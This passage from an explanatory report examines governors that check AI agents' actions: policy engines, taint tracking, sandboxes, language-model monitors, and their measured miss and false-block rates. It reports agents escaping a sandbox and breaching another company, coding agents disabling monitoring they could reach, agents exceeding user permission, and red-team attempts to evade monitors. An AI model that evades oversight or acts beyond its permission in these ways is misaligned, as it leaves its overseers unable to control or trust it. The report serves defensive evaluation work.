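Suppose a company has the correct version of the 5,000-dollar cap, which counts requests, and three tests for it. A single transfer of 6,000 dollars must fail. Two transfers of 2,000 dollars, one after the other, must pass. A third transfer of 2,000 dollars after those must fail. The tester tries three alterations:

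| Alteration | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|
| Raise the limit to $50,000 | Yes, because the $6,000 transfer now passes |
| Also deny a total of exactly $5,000 | No, because no test reaches exactly $5,000 |
| Count completed transfers plus the current one | No, because no test sends transfers together |

Each alteration that goes unnoticed points to a missing test. The last alteration is the mistake from AWS's example, and a test with three simultaneous transfers would catch it. To write the test for a total of exactly $5,000, someone has to decide whether that total should pass, and the company may never have decided this.

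For plain Cedar rules, a solver can supply the missing test by finding a request on which the original and altered rules disagree. If no such request exists, the alteration makes no difference and the tester can ignore it.

Real requests are another source of tests. Before a team accepts a change in Greenlight, it can see which recorded calls the change would block, and AWS lets companies run a Dogwood rule in a trial mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. Recorded calls are good for finding false blocks but less useful for finding missed violations, because most of the calls are legitimate and a log may contain few attacks or none.

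Mutation testing has its own limitation, since a tester can only alter rules that exist. The refund policy in this section limits the size of each refund but not how many a customer may receive. Altering its three rules would not reveal that gap, and neither would comparing the policy with an earlier version that had the same gap. Someone has to ask what the company wants to prevent and then check whether the policy prevents it.

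## Does the governor see every action, and see it correctly?

Even with the right refund policy and a flawless engine, a company can lose money if a refund bypasses the engine or reaches it with the wrong amount. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on two conditions. Complete mediation means that every action the policy covers reaches the governor before it takes effect. Faithful observation means that the facts the governor receives are true, including facts about who is acting and what happened earlier. The theorem about web-testing agents relies on the same two conditions.

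The governor can miss an action or receive a wrong description of it. If an agent issues a refund from its own script, the governor returns no verdict. If the hook reports a refund of 90 British pounds as 90 dollars, the governor's verdict is correct for the reported refund, but that isn't the refund the agent proposed. A missed action can also make later verdicts wrong. Reading a file may be harmless, but if nothing records it, the governor will lack a fact it needs when the agent later sends an email.

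### Where to stop an action

A check placed closer to a tool receives more information about each action but covers fewer actions. A hook on the refund tool receives the amount, currency and reason for each refund, but it doesn't run when someone issues a refund another way. A check in the kernel, the core of the operating system, covers every program's access to files and the network, but it receives only file names, addresses and raw data.

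The contract for web testing allows only GET and HEAD requests. On an encrypted connection, a kernel check can identify the server the agent is contacting but not the request type, so David and colleagues check the request type at the tool or at a proxy, before encryption. A designer can combine the kernel and proxy checks by making the kernel block all traffic that bypasses the proxy.

Palumbo and colleagues built a governor called FORGE, which intercepts actions by wrapping the functions that agent frameworks use to run tools. It also wraps the common software libraries for web requests, in case a tool's own code contacts a website. They make no guarantees about actions taken by any other route.

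AgentDojo, a benchmark with planted attacks, counted 0.9 percent of attacks as successful in the test of FORGE, but this included some attempts that FORGE had blocked. Without those, the figure was 0.2 percent. All the remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in that test.

A company that uses another firm's agent may be unable to intercept the agent's actions. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the company may receive only logs, so its governor can detect violations but not prevent them. Even where a company can intercept actions, they call full coverage "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant", because an agent that writes code might create a new route around the interception.

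Coverage is hard even for a company that controls its own systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. In findings published in October 2026, it estimated that the system covered only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, as CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and evaluations of its frontier models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This system mainly raises alarms instead of holding actions, but it needs coverage just as much to do so.

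### Keeping the governor out of the agent's reach

Many frameworks run guardrails inside the agent's own program. Kaptein and colleagues do not count these as governance, because an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them, and because nobody can update or audit them separately from the agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents doing ordinary coding work altered monitoring they could reach, and that some workloads they launched ran unmonitored.

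The risk arises when one of the agent's tools runs model-written code that can access the same memory or files as the governor.

FORGE is only partly separate from the agent. Its decision engine is a separate service that verifies the credential sent with each action, so an agent cannot pass as a manager by claiming to be one. But the wrappers that hold the actions run inside the agent's software. Palumbo and colleagues exclude any policy that would let the agent modify that running software or the policy. An agent that can only look up orders and issue refunds easily meets this condition, but one that runs arbitrary commands meets it only if those commands run outside that software.

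The usual place is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach, but a sandbox can have flaws too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers around models in training: sandboxes that restrict their privileges, virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computer, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these layers by having its strongest models continually try to get out. The company says it no longer relies on sandboxing alone, because in July 2026 its agents escaped from a sandbox and later breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. Replaying a known incident is an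 easy test, but it shows the value of a second check that doesn't depend on the first.

If a governor judges actions by what came before, the agent must also be unable to alter the record of past events. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026, recommend keeping transcripts of agents' work in storage where each entry can be written only once, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI wants this for investigating incidents, but it would also protect the record a governor relies on.

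### An email that depends on what came before

Palumbo and colleagues explain how FORGE uses history with the following example:

1. A user asks the agent to summarise a document from an outside supplier.
2. The agent opens the document.
3. The file system returns the text, which contains a planted instruction.
4. The agent opens a confidential internal file.
5. The file system returns its contents.
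6. The agent tries to send an email to someone outside the company.

The governor has to decide on the sixth event. The call to the email tool may look the same as one that sends a harmless summary, so the governor cannot decide from the call alone.

FORGE therefore keeps a graph that links each new event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. A tool's result depends on the call that requested it, and a model's output depends on every message in its input. So the email depends on both the supplier's document and the confidential file.

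The policy is written in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In slightly simplified notation, with e and d standing for events and a for the proposed action, it has five rules:

```
Tainted(e)    if  UntrustedInput(e)
Tainted(e)    if  DependsOn(e, d) and Tainted(d)

HasSecret(e)  if  SensitiveInput(e)
HasSecret(e)  if  DependsOn(e, d) and HasSecret(d)

Deny(a)       if  ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)
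```

The first rule marks the supplier's document as tainted because it came from outside. The second rule taints anything that depends on a tainted event, so the email is tainted too. The next two rules work the same way for confidential data. The last rule denies the email because it is both tainted and confidential and goes to an outsider.

The verdict on the same email changes with what the agent read first:

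| What the agent read | Tainted? | Has a secret? | Does the policy deny the email? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's document | Yes | No | No |
| The confidential file | No | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row may be surprising, but this policy defends against planted instructions, so it does not stop an agent from sending out a confidential file by its own mistake. A company that also wants to prevent such mistakes can delete "Tainted(a)" from the last rule, but the policy will then block every outside email that depends on confidential data.

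The second and fourth rules are recursive (each refers to itself), so they can follow influence through any number of steps. If the agent passes its notes to a second agent, which passes a draft to a third, the third agent's email is still tainted. Despite the recursion, Datalog always reaches a verdict, because the graph contains a finite number of events.

A plain log would be less precise when several agents work at once. If one agent opens the supplier's document a second before another sends an email, the log shows only which came first. In FORGE's graph, the document taints the email only if a chain of messages or results leads from the document to the email.

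### How FORGE gets its facts

Someone has to specify for FORGE which folders contain untrusted documents, which files are confidential and which addresses are external. A mistake in this information leads to wrong verdicts, just as a wrong label does in Tether.

Facts about approvals can come from the graph. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. An agent may request drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration's database only if a supervisor has approved it in the same session and the agent's user has the right role. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because a blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct with and without FORGE, but FORGE raised the average trial time from 59 seconds to 67.

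Timing matters too, because if the engine judged the email before the confidential file appeared in its graph, it would find no secret. FORGE numbers its records, and the engine waits until it has everything the proposed action depends on. The wait is short. With 32 agents running at once, the median time for a verdict was 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agents' side. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that if a single function starts several tasks at the same time, the engine may still decide before all their events are in the graph.

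The graph also contains links that reflect no real influence. FORGE cannot detect which parts of its input a model used, so it treats all of them as used. An agent that has read both files and then emails an outside guest about parking would also be blocked. Palumbo and colleagues accept this because an extra link can only make a policy like this one stricter, while a missing link can hide a violation.

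A test on AgentDojo compared two policies. One, designed by another group, blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The other checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded at similarly low rates under both, but the agent completed only 33.2 percent of its ordinary tasks under the first policy, against 62.5 percent under the second and 83.7 percent without FORGE. The second policy recovered more than half of the tasks lost under the first by using more detailed facts.

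### Commands that do not reveal their effects

Unlike an email tool, a command line has no fixed purpose. When an agent types "python report.py", it starts a program that could read any file, change any setting or contact any server that its permissions allow. Nobody can reliably predict from the text of the command what the program will do. Running the command to find out would be too late to stop a forbidden upload.

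Tether runs the command first but delays its effects. Sistla and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. Tether places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but anything it writes or deletes changes only the layer.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, read it or connect to a server.
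3. Tether translates these calls into the actions that its policy covers. For example, if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether records a copy.
4. If the command tries to send something over the network, a proxy holds the request while the engine judges everything the command has done so far. The proxy then forwards or drops it.
5. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

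Tether can discard changes to files but cannot recall a sent message, which is the limit that Ligatti and colleagues described. If a command makes a permitted upload and then does something forbidden, Tether discards the command's file changes but cannot undo the upload.

In the server list example, the list starts with the label "sensitive" and the status report with the label "public". A simplified policy allows uploads of public files only.

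| Step | System calls | What Tether infers | Label of the report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | Open, read, connect, send | Upload of the report | Public | Allow |
| 2. Copy the server list over the report | Open, read, write | Copy from the list to the report | Changes from public to sensitive | Allow |
| 3. Upload the report again | Open, read, connect, send | Upload of the report | Sensitive | Deny |

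Steps 1 and 3 make the same system calls, so only the label differs.

If the agent copies the list to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the label moves with the data, so the same rule still denies the upload. The agent can still upload a file copied from a public template. Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, which keeps a log of events but no labels on files. A Dogwood policy needs a separate rule for each possible number of copies between the list and the upload. A broader rule could deny the upload of any file written after the agent read the list, but that would also block uploading the copy of the public template.

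### The cost of assuming the worst

System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether any data passed between them. Tether assumes that it did, which avoids missed violations but causes false blocks.

Tether blocked 74 harmless sessions, 17 of which involved reading confidential files. In a typical case, the agent searched the whole disk for a word, and the search program opened every file, including the confidential ones. The system calls look the same whether or not the program used anything from those files. Sistla and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls.

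When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false blocks produces many false alarms for each real one. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an attack and Tether stops it. At the measured rate of 4.7 percent, it would also block about 47 of the 999 harmless sessions. The 17 cases would account for about 11 of those. People who review 47 false alarms for each real one may start approving them without looking.

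Tether also stops tracing when a command finishes, so it does not cover programs that keep running in the background. It does not interpret database queries. It decrypts web traffic only for the simulated servers in its experiments, so a company would have to add a decrypting proxy to inspect real encrypted traffic the same way.

A governor can still block actions it cannot track. Sistla and colleagues tried a stricter policy that blocks all background programs and database connections. They tested it on the replayable sessions they had excluded from the main test. It could intercept 71.5 percent of these sessions on one benchmark and 36.3 percent on the other. This closes the gap in coverage, but it would also block the many legitimate tasks that need a database.

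### Testing the observations

The Lean proofs about Tether start from the list of inferred actions. If the list is wrong, the theorems still hold, but they apply to a list that doesn't match what happened. Sistla and colleagues call the component that produces the list a best-effort prototype and tested it in two ways.

In the first, a program generated random workflows. Each workflow was a chain of steps that moved data between labelled files and ended in an action that the policy might forbid. Because the program had planned the workflow, it could work out the correct labels and verdict without observing anything. It then turned the workflow into a script, choosing at random among the ways an operating system can carry out each step. Tether ran the script, and the testers compared Tether's labels and verdict with the correct ones. A disagreement revealed a mistake in the observations.

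This resembles the differential testing of Cedar and shares one weakness with it. The generator can use only the methods of moving data that its authors gave it, so any method they overlooked would be missing from the tests.

The second test used an adversary that could look for such methods itself. Sistla and colleagues told an agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get around Tether in a simulated environment. In five tasks it tried to send out a confidential file, and in five others it tried to change a protected one. It had up to 15 rounds per task and could adapt to earlier denials. The developers fixed the faults they found in each version of Tether, and successful violations fell from 40 percent to none over three versions.

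Repairing these faults clearly improved Tether, but the final zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If we treat the ten tasks as independent trials, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26 percent per task, with 95 percent confidence. A second model discarded any action outside the scope that Tether claims to cover, so the experiment did not test those routes. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also not among the strongest models of late 2026.

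Sistla and colleagues argue that repairs to a system like this last, because each successful violation comes from a definite fault that a programmer can remove, whereas a reworded prompt may fail again on a similar input. That is an advantage, but the faults also show that earlier versions were imperfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, even though the engine behind them had machine-checked proofs. A claim that the whole channel is perfect must also cover the observing component, and the evidence for that component comes from tests.

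### Facts from outside the system

Some facts do not appear in any system call or message. For example, the governor needs records that someone else keeps to check whether a doctor's licence is valid or whether a drug is safe with a patient's other medicines. If it relies on the agent for such facts, it will repeat any errors the agent makes about them.

Salfeld-Nebgen proposes that independent authorities confirm each fact with a digital signature. When an agent wants to prescribe a controlled drug, the procedure is as follows:

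1. The agent declares the action. The governor issues a random identifier for this request and lists the confirmations that it needs.
2. The agent contacts the patient-records system, a drug-interaction service and the licensing register.
3. Each of them checks its own records and signs a statement that contains its finding, the identifier and an expiry time.
4. The governor verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure that no statement is missing, and evaluates the policy.

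The agent carries the statements but cannot forge them, because it does not have the signing keys. It cannot reuse a statement for another prescription, because the identifier would not match, or save one for later, because the statement expires.

The identifier has to refer to the details of the request as well as the request itself. In Salfeld-Nebgen's sample statement, the drug-interaction service confirms that it found no problem, but the statement names neither the patient nor the drug. The service therefore needs to learn from the governor, not the agent, which prescription the identifier refers to. Otherwise an agent that mixed up two patients could get a valid signature for the wrong patient.

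Some facts, such as the correct dose, require a calculation. For these, the agent can run a program that the governor's operators have approved and submit a proof that this exact program produced the result. Secure hardware or cryptography can provide the proof.

A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. The authority's records may be wrong, or a thief may have stolen its key. The facts may also change after the check. If a statement about a licence is valid for five minutes and the register revokes the licence after one, the governor will accept the old statement for another four. A shorter validity period reduces this risk but does not remove it. When a fact can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests checking it again just before the action.

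Separate authorities can reduce the part of Littlewood and Rushby's C that comes from shared data, such as an order database that both the agent and the governor read. The refund policy has a similar weakness because the agent supplies the required reason code. The engine can confirm that "damaged" is a permitted reason, but not that the lamp arrived broken. A signed report from the delivery company would be better evidence, but for a 60-dollar refund it might cost more than it saves. Salfeld-Nebgen likewise reserves the method for high-stakes actions, because collecting several statements takes time and each authority must run a service to issue them.

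## What if the governor is itself a language model?

A governor has to understand a customer's email to judge whether it describes a broken lamp. Some companies therefore use a language model as the governor, or as part of it. One such governor, Auto Mode, became the default in August for individual and team subscribers to Anthropic's coding tool, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

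### Rules about meaning

Developers write many rules that simple permission settings cannot express. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in a plain-text file with the tool's built-in permission rules, which match commands, file paths and internet domains. An automatic classifier estimated that the built-in rules could enforce 16.6 percent of the developers' rules, and labels from human annotators suggest the true share is lower. The built-in rules cannot enforce "Never commit secrets", for example, because they do not check what a file contains.

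More capable code closes part of this gap. Tether sees every file a command opens and every request it sends, but Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest, a system administration benchmark, and 22.1 percent in LinuxArena, a software engineering benchmark, can be understood only by reading their content. No formal monitor can handle those sessions. The percentages seem to cover only the sessions left out of their main test. David and colleagues set the same limit. Their theorem doesn't cover attack code hidden in the body of a permitted request, which they leave to semantic checks that an attacker may be able to get past.

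Claude Code's Auto Mode lets harmless tools on a fixed list, such as file search, run without review, and it also allows edits inside the project folder. A classifier, which is a language model with standing instructions, judges everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The classifier first answers yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks, it reviews the same input again, reasoning step by step, and gives the final verdict. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action wrongly, or the tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive.

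Auto-review is OpenAI's counterpart for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a second agent that approves or denies requests to act outside the sandbox.

### Tether and Auto Mode on the same sessions

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode by replaying 344 harmful and 1,590 harmless sessions. They ran Auto Mode on Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy and lists added to its instructions.

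| Governor | Harmful sessions stopped | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the written policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Giving Auto Mode the policy cut its false blocks by almost two thirds, but Auto Mode then missed eight more attacks. Sistla and colleagues found that it was inconsistent about requests to hosts outside the policy's list, though ordinary code can check these easily. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

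The totals combine benchmarks with very different results. With the written policy, Auto Mode missed 35 of 199 attacks in MonitoringBenchHonest but only 2 of 145 in LinuxArena. In LinuxArena it also blocked 1.7 percent of the harmless sessions, compared with 5.0 percent for Tether. A company whose work resembles LinuxArena might reasonably prefer Auto Mode.

The comparison also favours Tether. Its developers ran the test, tuned its policy on the same benchmarks and, more importantly, left out the attacks that depend on content. If a quarter of all attacks were of that kind and Tether missed every one, it would stop 75 percent of attacks overall. Auto Mode with the written policy would do better if it caught about a third of the content attacks, but the experiment did not test it on them.

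The result supports dividing the work between code and a model. When code can observe an action and a rule can describe it, code applies the rule more consistently than this model did.

### Error rates from the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures for their own governors:

| Test | Missed violations | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Auto Mode: 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | – |
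| Auto Mode: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Auto Mode: 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
| Auto-review: synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review: synthetic attacks through planted instructions | 0.7% | – |
| Auto-review: real requests to leave the sandbox | – | 0.9% |

Auto Mode's 0.4 percent false-block rate could reflect much the same behaviour as the 9.7 percent that Sistla and colleagues measured, because the first is a share of tool calls and the second is a share of sessions. If Auto Mode wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of calls and the errors are independent, about 9.5 percent of sessions with 25 calls will contain at least one false block.

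Auto-review's 0.7 percent miss rate covers three types of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. Including destructive deletions and tampering raises the rate to 9.8 percent, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of these misses were not very serious.

Auto Mode's two stages show how reducing one kind of error can increase the other. The first stage by itself would miss 6.6 percent of the 52 real actions and wrongly block 8.5 percent of ordinary calls. The second stage removes most of the false blocks but also reverses some correct ones, which raises the miss rate to 17 percent. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent.

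In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier detects the overwrite but treats the request as permission for it.

Harder cases produce much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and used ambiguous user instructions. Auto Mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8 percent of the actions that did not. Earlier rules let some of the missed actions through before they reached the classifier, but even among unauthorised actions of the kind the classifier reviews, it missed 70.3 percent. The testers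 deliberately chose borderline cases, so these figures don't estimate everyday performance, but they show how much a miss rate depends on the cases tested.

### Can a guard model read a permission?

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow authorisation or merely react to actions that sound risky. Each scenario keeps the action the same and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's authority is active and forbidden after a manager withdraws it. A guard that always approves or always refuses gets half the cases wrong.

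Two of the eight guards, the general model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's guard model GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A refund can sound harmless and still be unauthorised, so a filter for harmful content is a poor substitute for a governor.

The researchers then gave three of the models 1,215 requests from public examples for two policy engines, Cedar and OpenFGA, and used the engines' verdicts as the correct answers.

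| Model | Correct | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests denied (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 84.2% | Not the main problem | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | Not the main problem |

In its one wrong approval, Qwen3.5-27B let Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it, which the policy doesn't allow. An engine that follows the rule could not make this mistake, though it is a natural one for a reader. Qwen3.5-27B did very well here, but a company that already has the rule in Cedar gains nothing by using a model to apply it.

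### What a test can establish

Nobody can prove that a language model will apply a policy correctly to every request, so the case for a model-based governor has to rest on tests. Suppose it misses a share p of violations. The chance that it catches n independent violations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution:

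p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this upper limit is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use this shortcut when a study finds no side effects. By the same rule, Tether's 344 successes support an upper limit of about 0.9 percent. A governor would need about 30,000 trials without a miss to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

The limit holds only if the trials are independent, and benchmark sessions often aren't. The 344 attacks came from at most 85 different malicious tasks, and all 199 in MonitoringBenchHonest came from four. If sessions with the same malicious task succeed or fail together, the limit rises from 0.9 to about 3.5 percent.

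An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs has the same weakness. None of 720 attacks through planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models running in Auto Mode, which suggests an upper limit of 0.4 percent on the success rate for each model. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and 72 independent trials would support a limit of only 4 percent. The result is also weak evidence that the governor works, because Anthropic reports that only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against its latest models without it. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often, and OpenAI's governor, Auto-review, cut their success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

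A perfect test result also applies only to cases like those in the test. GPT-OSS Safeguard made no mistakes on Jing and colleagues' 160 scenarios but got 15.8 percent of the Cedar and OpenFGA requests wrong.

More testing helps up to a point. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would need 114 years. Repairing faults during testing doesn't make the method practical either. For one program, they extrapolated from the first six repairs and estimated that it would need 23, and that finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

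A refund governor doesn't need that reliability, and its tests can run much faster than real requests arrive. Butler and Finelli accept that faster testing makes very low failure rates measurable for some slow systems, but they point out that testers also need a way to check each answer. Cedar's Lean model checks the production engine's answers in microseconds. For a rule about meaning, people have to decide the correct answer. If an expert needs five minutes per case, 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours, and experts have to judge new kinds of cases as agents change.

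The experts also disagree. Jing and colleagues had 200 cases labeled by three specialists, who were unanimous on 186. After discussing the other 14, the specialists reversed the majority's label on three, or 1.5 percent of all cases. A test scored with such majority labels cannot show that a governor errs only once in 10,000 cases. To measure an error rate that low, the company would first have to decide more precisely what its rule means.

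### One harmful session in 10,000

The earlier estimate of 47 false alarms for each attack assumed that one session in 1,000 was harmful. If only one in 10,000 is, Tether blocks about 470 harmless sessions for each harmful one it stops, so a blocked session has about a 0.2 percent chance of being harmful. Auto Mode blocks about 390 harmless sessions for each harmful one it stops with the written policy, and more than 1,000 with default rules.

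Some evidence supports the worry that reviewers will stop looking. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6 percent of these commands, while Auto Mode stopped 89 percent of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 prompts. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, but the decline suggests that sending every doubtful case to a person is a weak safeguard.

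A false block does much less harm if the agent can recover from it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI, 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. When agents can recover like this, a company can tolerate a higher false-block rate than it could if every block ended the session.

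### When governor and agent make the same mistake

A governor made from a language model may misread a request in the same way as the agent, especially if both use the same model. This arrangement is common. OpenAI's code reviewer, which checks every proposed change to the company's code, is part of the same model as its code generator (Trębacz, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Auto Mode similarly used one Claude model to judge the actions of other Claude models.

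All 52 cases behind Anthropic's 17 percent were real mistakes by a Claude agent, so the figure estimates how often the governor fails when the agent has already failed. A company can therefore multiply it by the agent's error rate without assuming that the two fail independently. If an agent oversteps on 1 call in 1,000, about 17 violations get through per 100,000 calls. Using the 5.7 percent from the synthetic leaks would give about six.

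Shared misreadings would produce that threefold difference, but they may not be the cause, since leaking data may be easier to recognise than exceeding a vague instruction. The real figure may also be worse than 17 percent, because the 52 cases include only mistakes that a person or a later check noticed, and so leave out any that looked reasonable to everyone.

The experiment with the testers allows a more direct calculation, although it compares a model with people. Auto Mode missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have stopped about 16 of those if their errors were independent of Auto Mode's, but they stopped only 6. They stopped 14.6 percent of the commands that Auto Mode caught and 5.2 percent of those it missed. People and models tend to miss the same commands despite their differences, so two similar models probably share even more of their misses.

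Choosing a governor from another company should help somewhat, but the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents suggests the benefit will be modest. Hiding the agent's explanations from the governor may help too. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on real overstepping when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of tools, perhaps because the agent's account biased it.

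### Different verdicts on the same case

Cedar always returns the same verdict for the same request, but a language model may not. Sistla and colleagues observed that Auto Mode could judge the same session differently across runs.

Inconsistent verdicts matter when an agent tries again after a denial. If a governor misses a particular forbidden action 10 percent of the time and its verdicts are independent, the action has about a 27 percent chance of getting through in three attempts. Auto Mode limits the attempts by handing control to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, but this doesn't make the verdicts consistent. Asking the model several times and taking the majority verdict would remove some of the random variation, though it wouldn't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

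Small changes to the form of the question also alter the verdicts. When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured answer that listed the policy's requirements and the evidence, it correctly denied only 22 of the 80 forbidden actions. Its answers on the other 58 were so badly formatted that the software couldn't read them. The software blocked every action without a readable verdict, so it stopped all 80 forbidden actions but let through only 10 of the 80 lawful ones.

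When the researchers forced the output into the right format, every answer became readable. The model still approved no forbidden actions in that run, and lawful approvals rose from 10 to 71. But in repeated runs with some randomness, it approved up to six forbidden actions. Counting only blocked violations would have made the broken version look at least as good as the working one.

Repairs can also break cases that used to work. After the research company Apollo Research attacked Auto Mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it was protecting. On separate attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement seems to generalise, but unlike a repair to Tether, it didn't come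 from finding and removing a specific fault.

### Do more checkers help?

Requiring two models to agree increases false blocks, just as requiring two engines to agree does. When Jing and colleagues put GPT-OSS Safeguard behind Qwen3.5-27B, it eliminated the only wrong approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests.

Adding agents to a team and asking them to check each other has even less predictable results. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

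A team of one manager and eight programmers made choices that were much less safe than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and about 5 with the older Opus 4.1. But a stronger model doesn't reliably widen the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

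The researchers tried having dedicated reviewers, other programmers or the manager review the work. None of these closed the gap in the sepsis task, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped with only some models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer was responsible for meeting them and had authority to change anyone's work.

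Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents in the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker in the news task.

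The experiment used only Claude models and didn't test governors. A governor already has some of what the successful teams had, since its job is explicit and it can stop an action. But a chain of model reviewers that each check one step could repeat the failure if none of them is responsible for the combined effect. A company that adds a reviewer should therefore have it check something no one else checks, such as whether all of today's refunds to one customer make sense together.

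### Putting the model behind fixed rules

There are good reasons to use a model despite these error rates. Judging one action is often easier than completing a task, which may take hundreds of steps. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that an agent trained to finish its task tends to treat a restriction as an obstacle, while a reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Their reviewer used GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and they found that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and what the user wanted. The results for the two Qwen models are consistent with this. A model-based governor can therefore improve with each generation, although every new version needs new tests.

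A language model can also work alongside ordinary code. If an action runs only when the fixed rules and the model both allow it, the rules keep their guarantee whatever the model does. This is because vetoing an action has the same effect on the rules as the agent never proposing it, and David and colleagues' theorem already covers every possible agent. In Tether, a company can set this up by making the fixed policy required, so that nothing else can reverse its denials.

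The drawback is again false blocks. If the rules block 4.7 percent of harmless sessions and the model blocks 3.5 percent, the combination blocks between 4.7 and 8.2 percent, depending on how many of those sessions both block.

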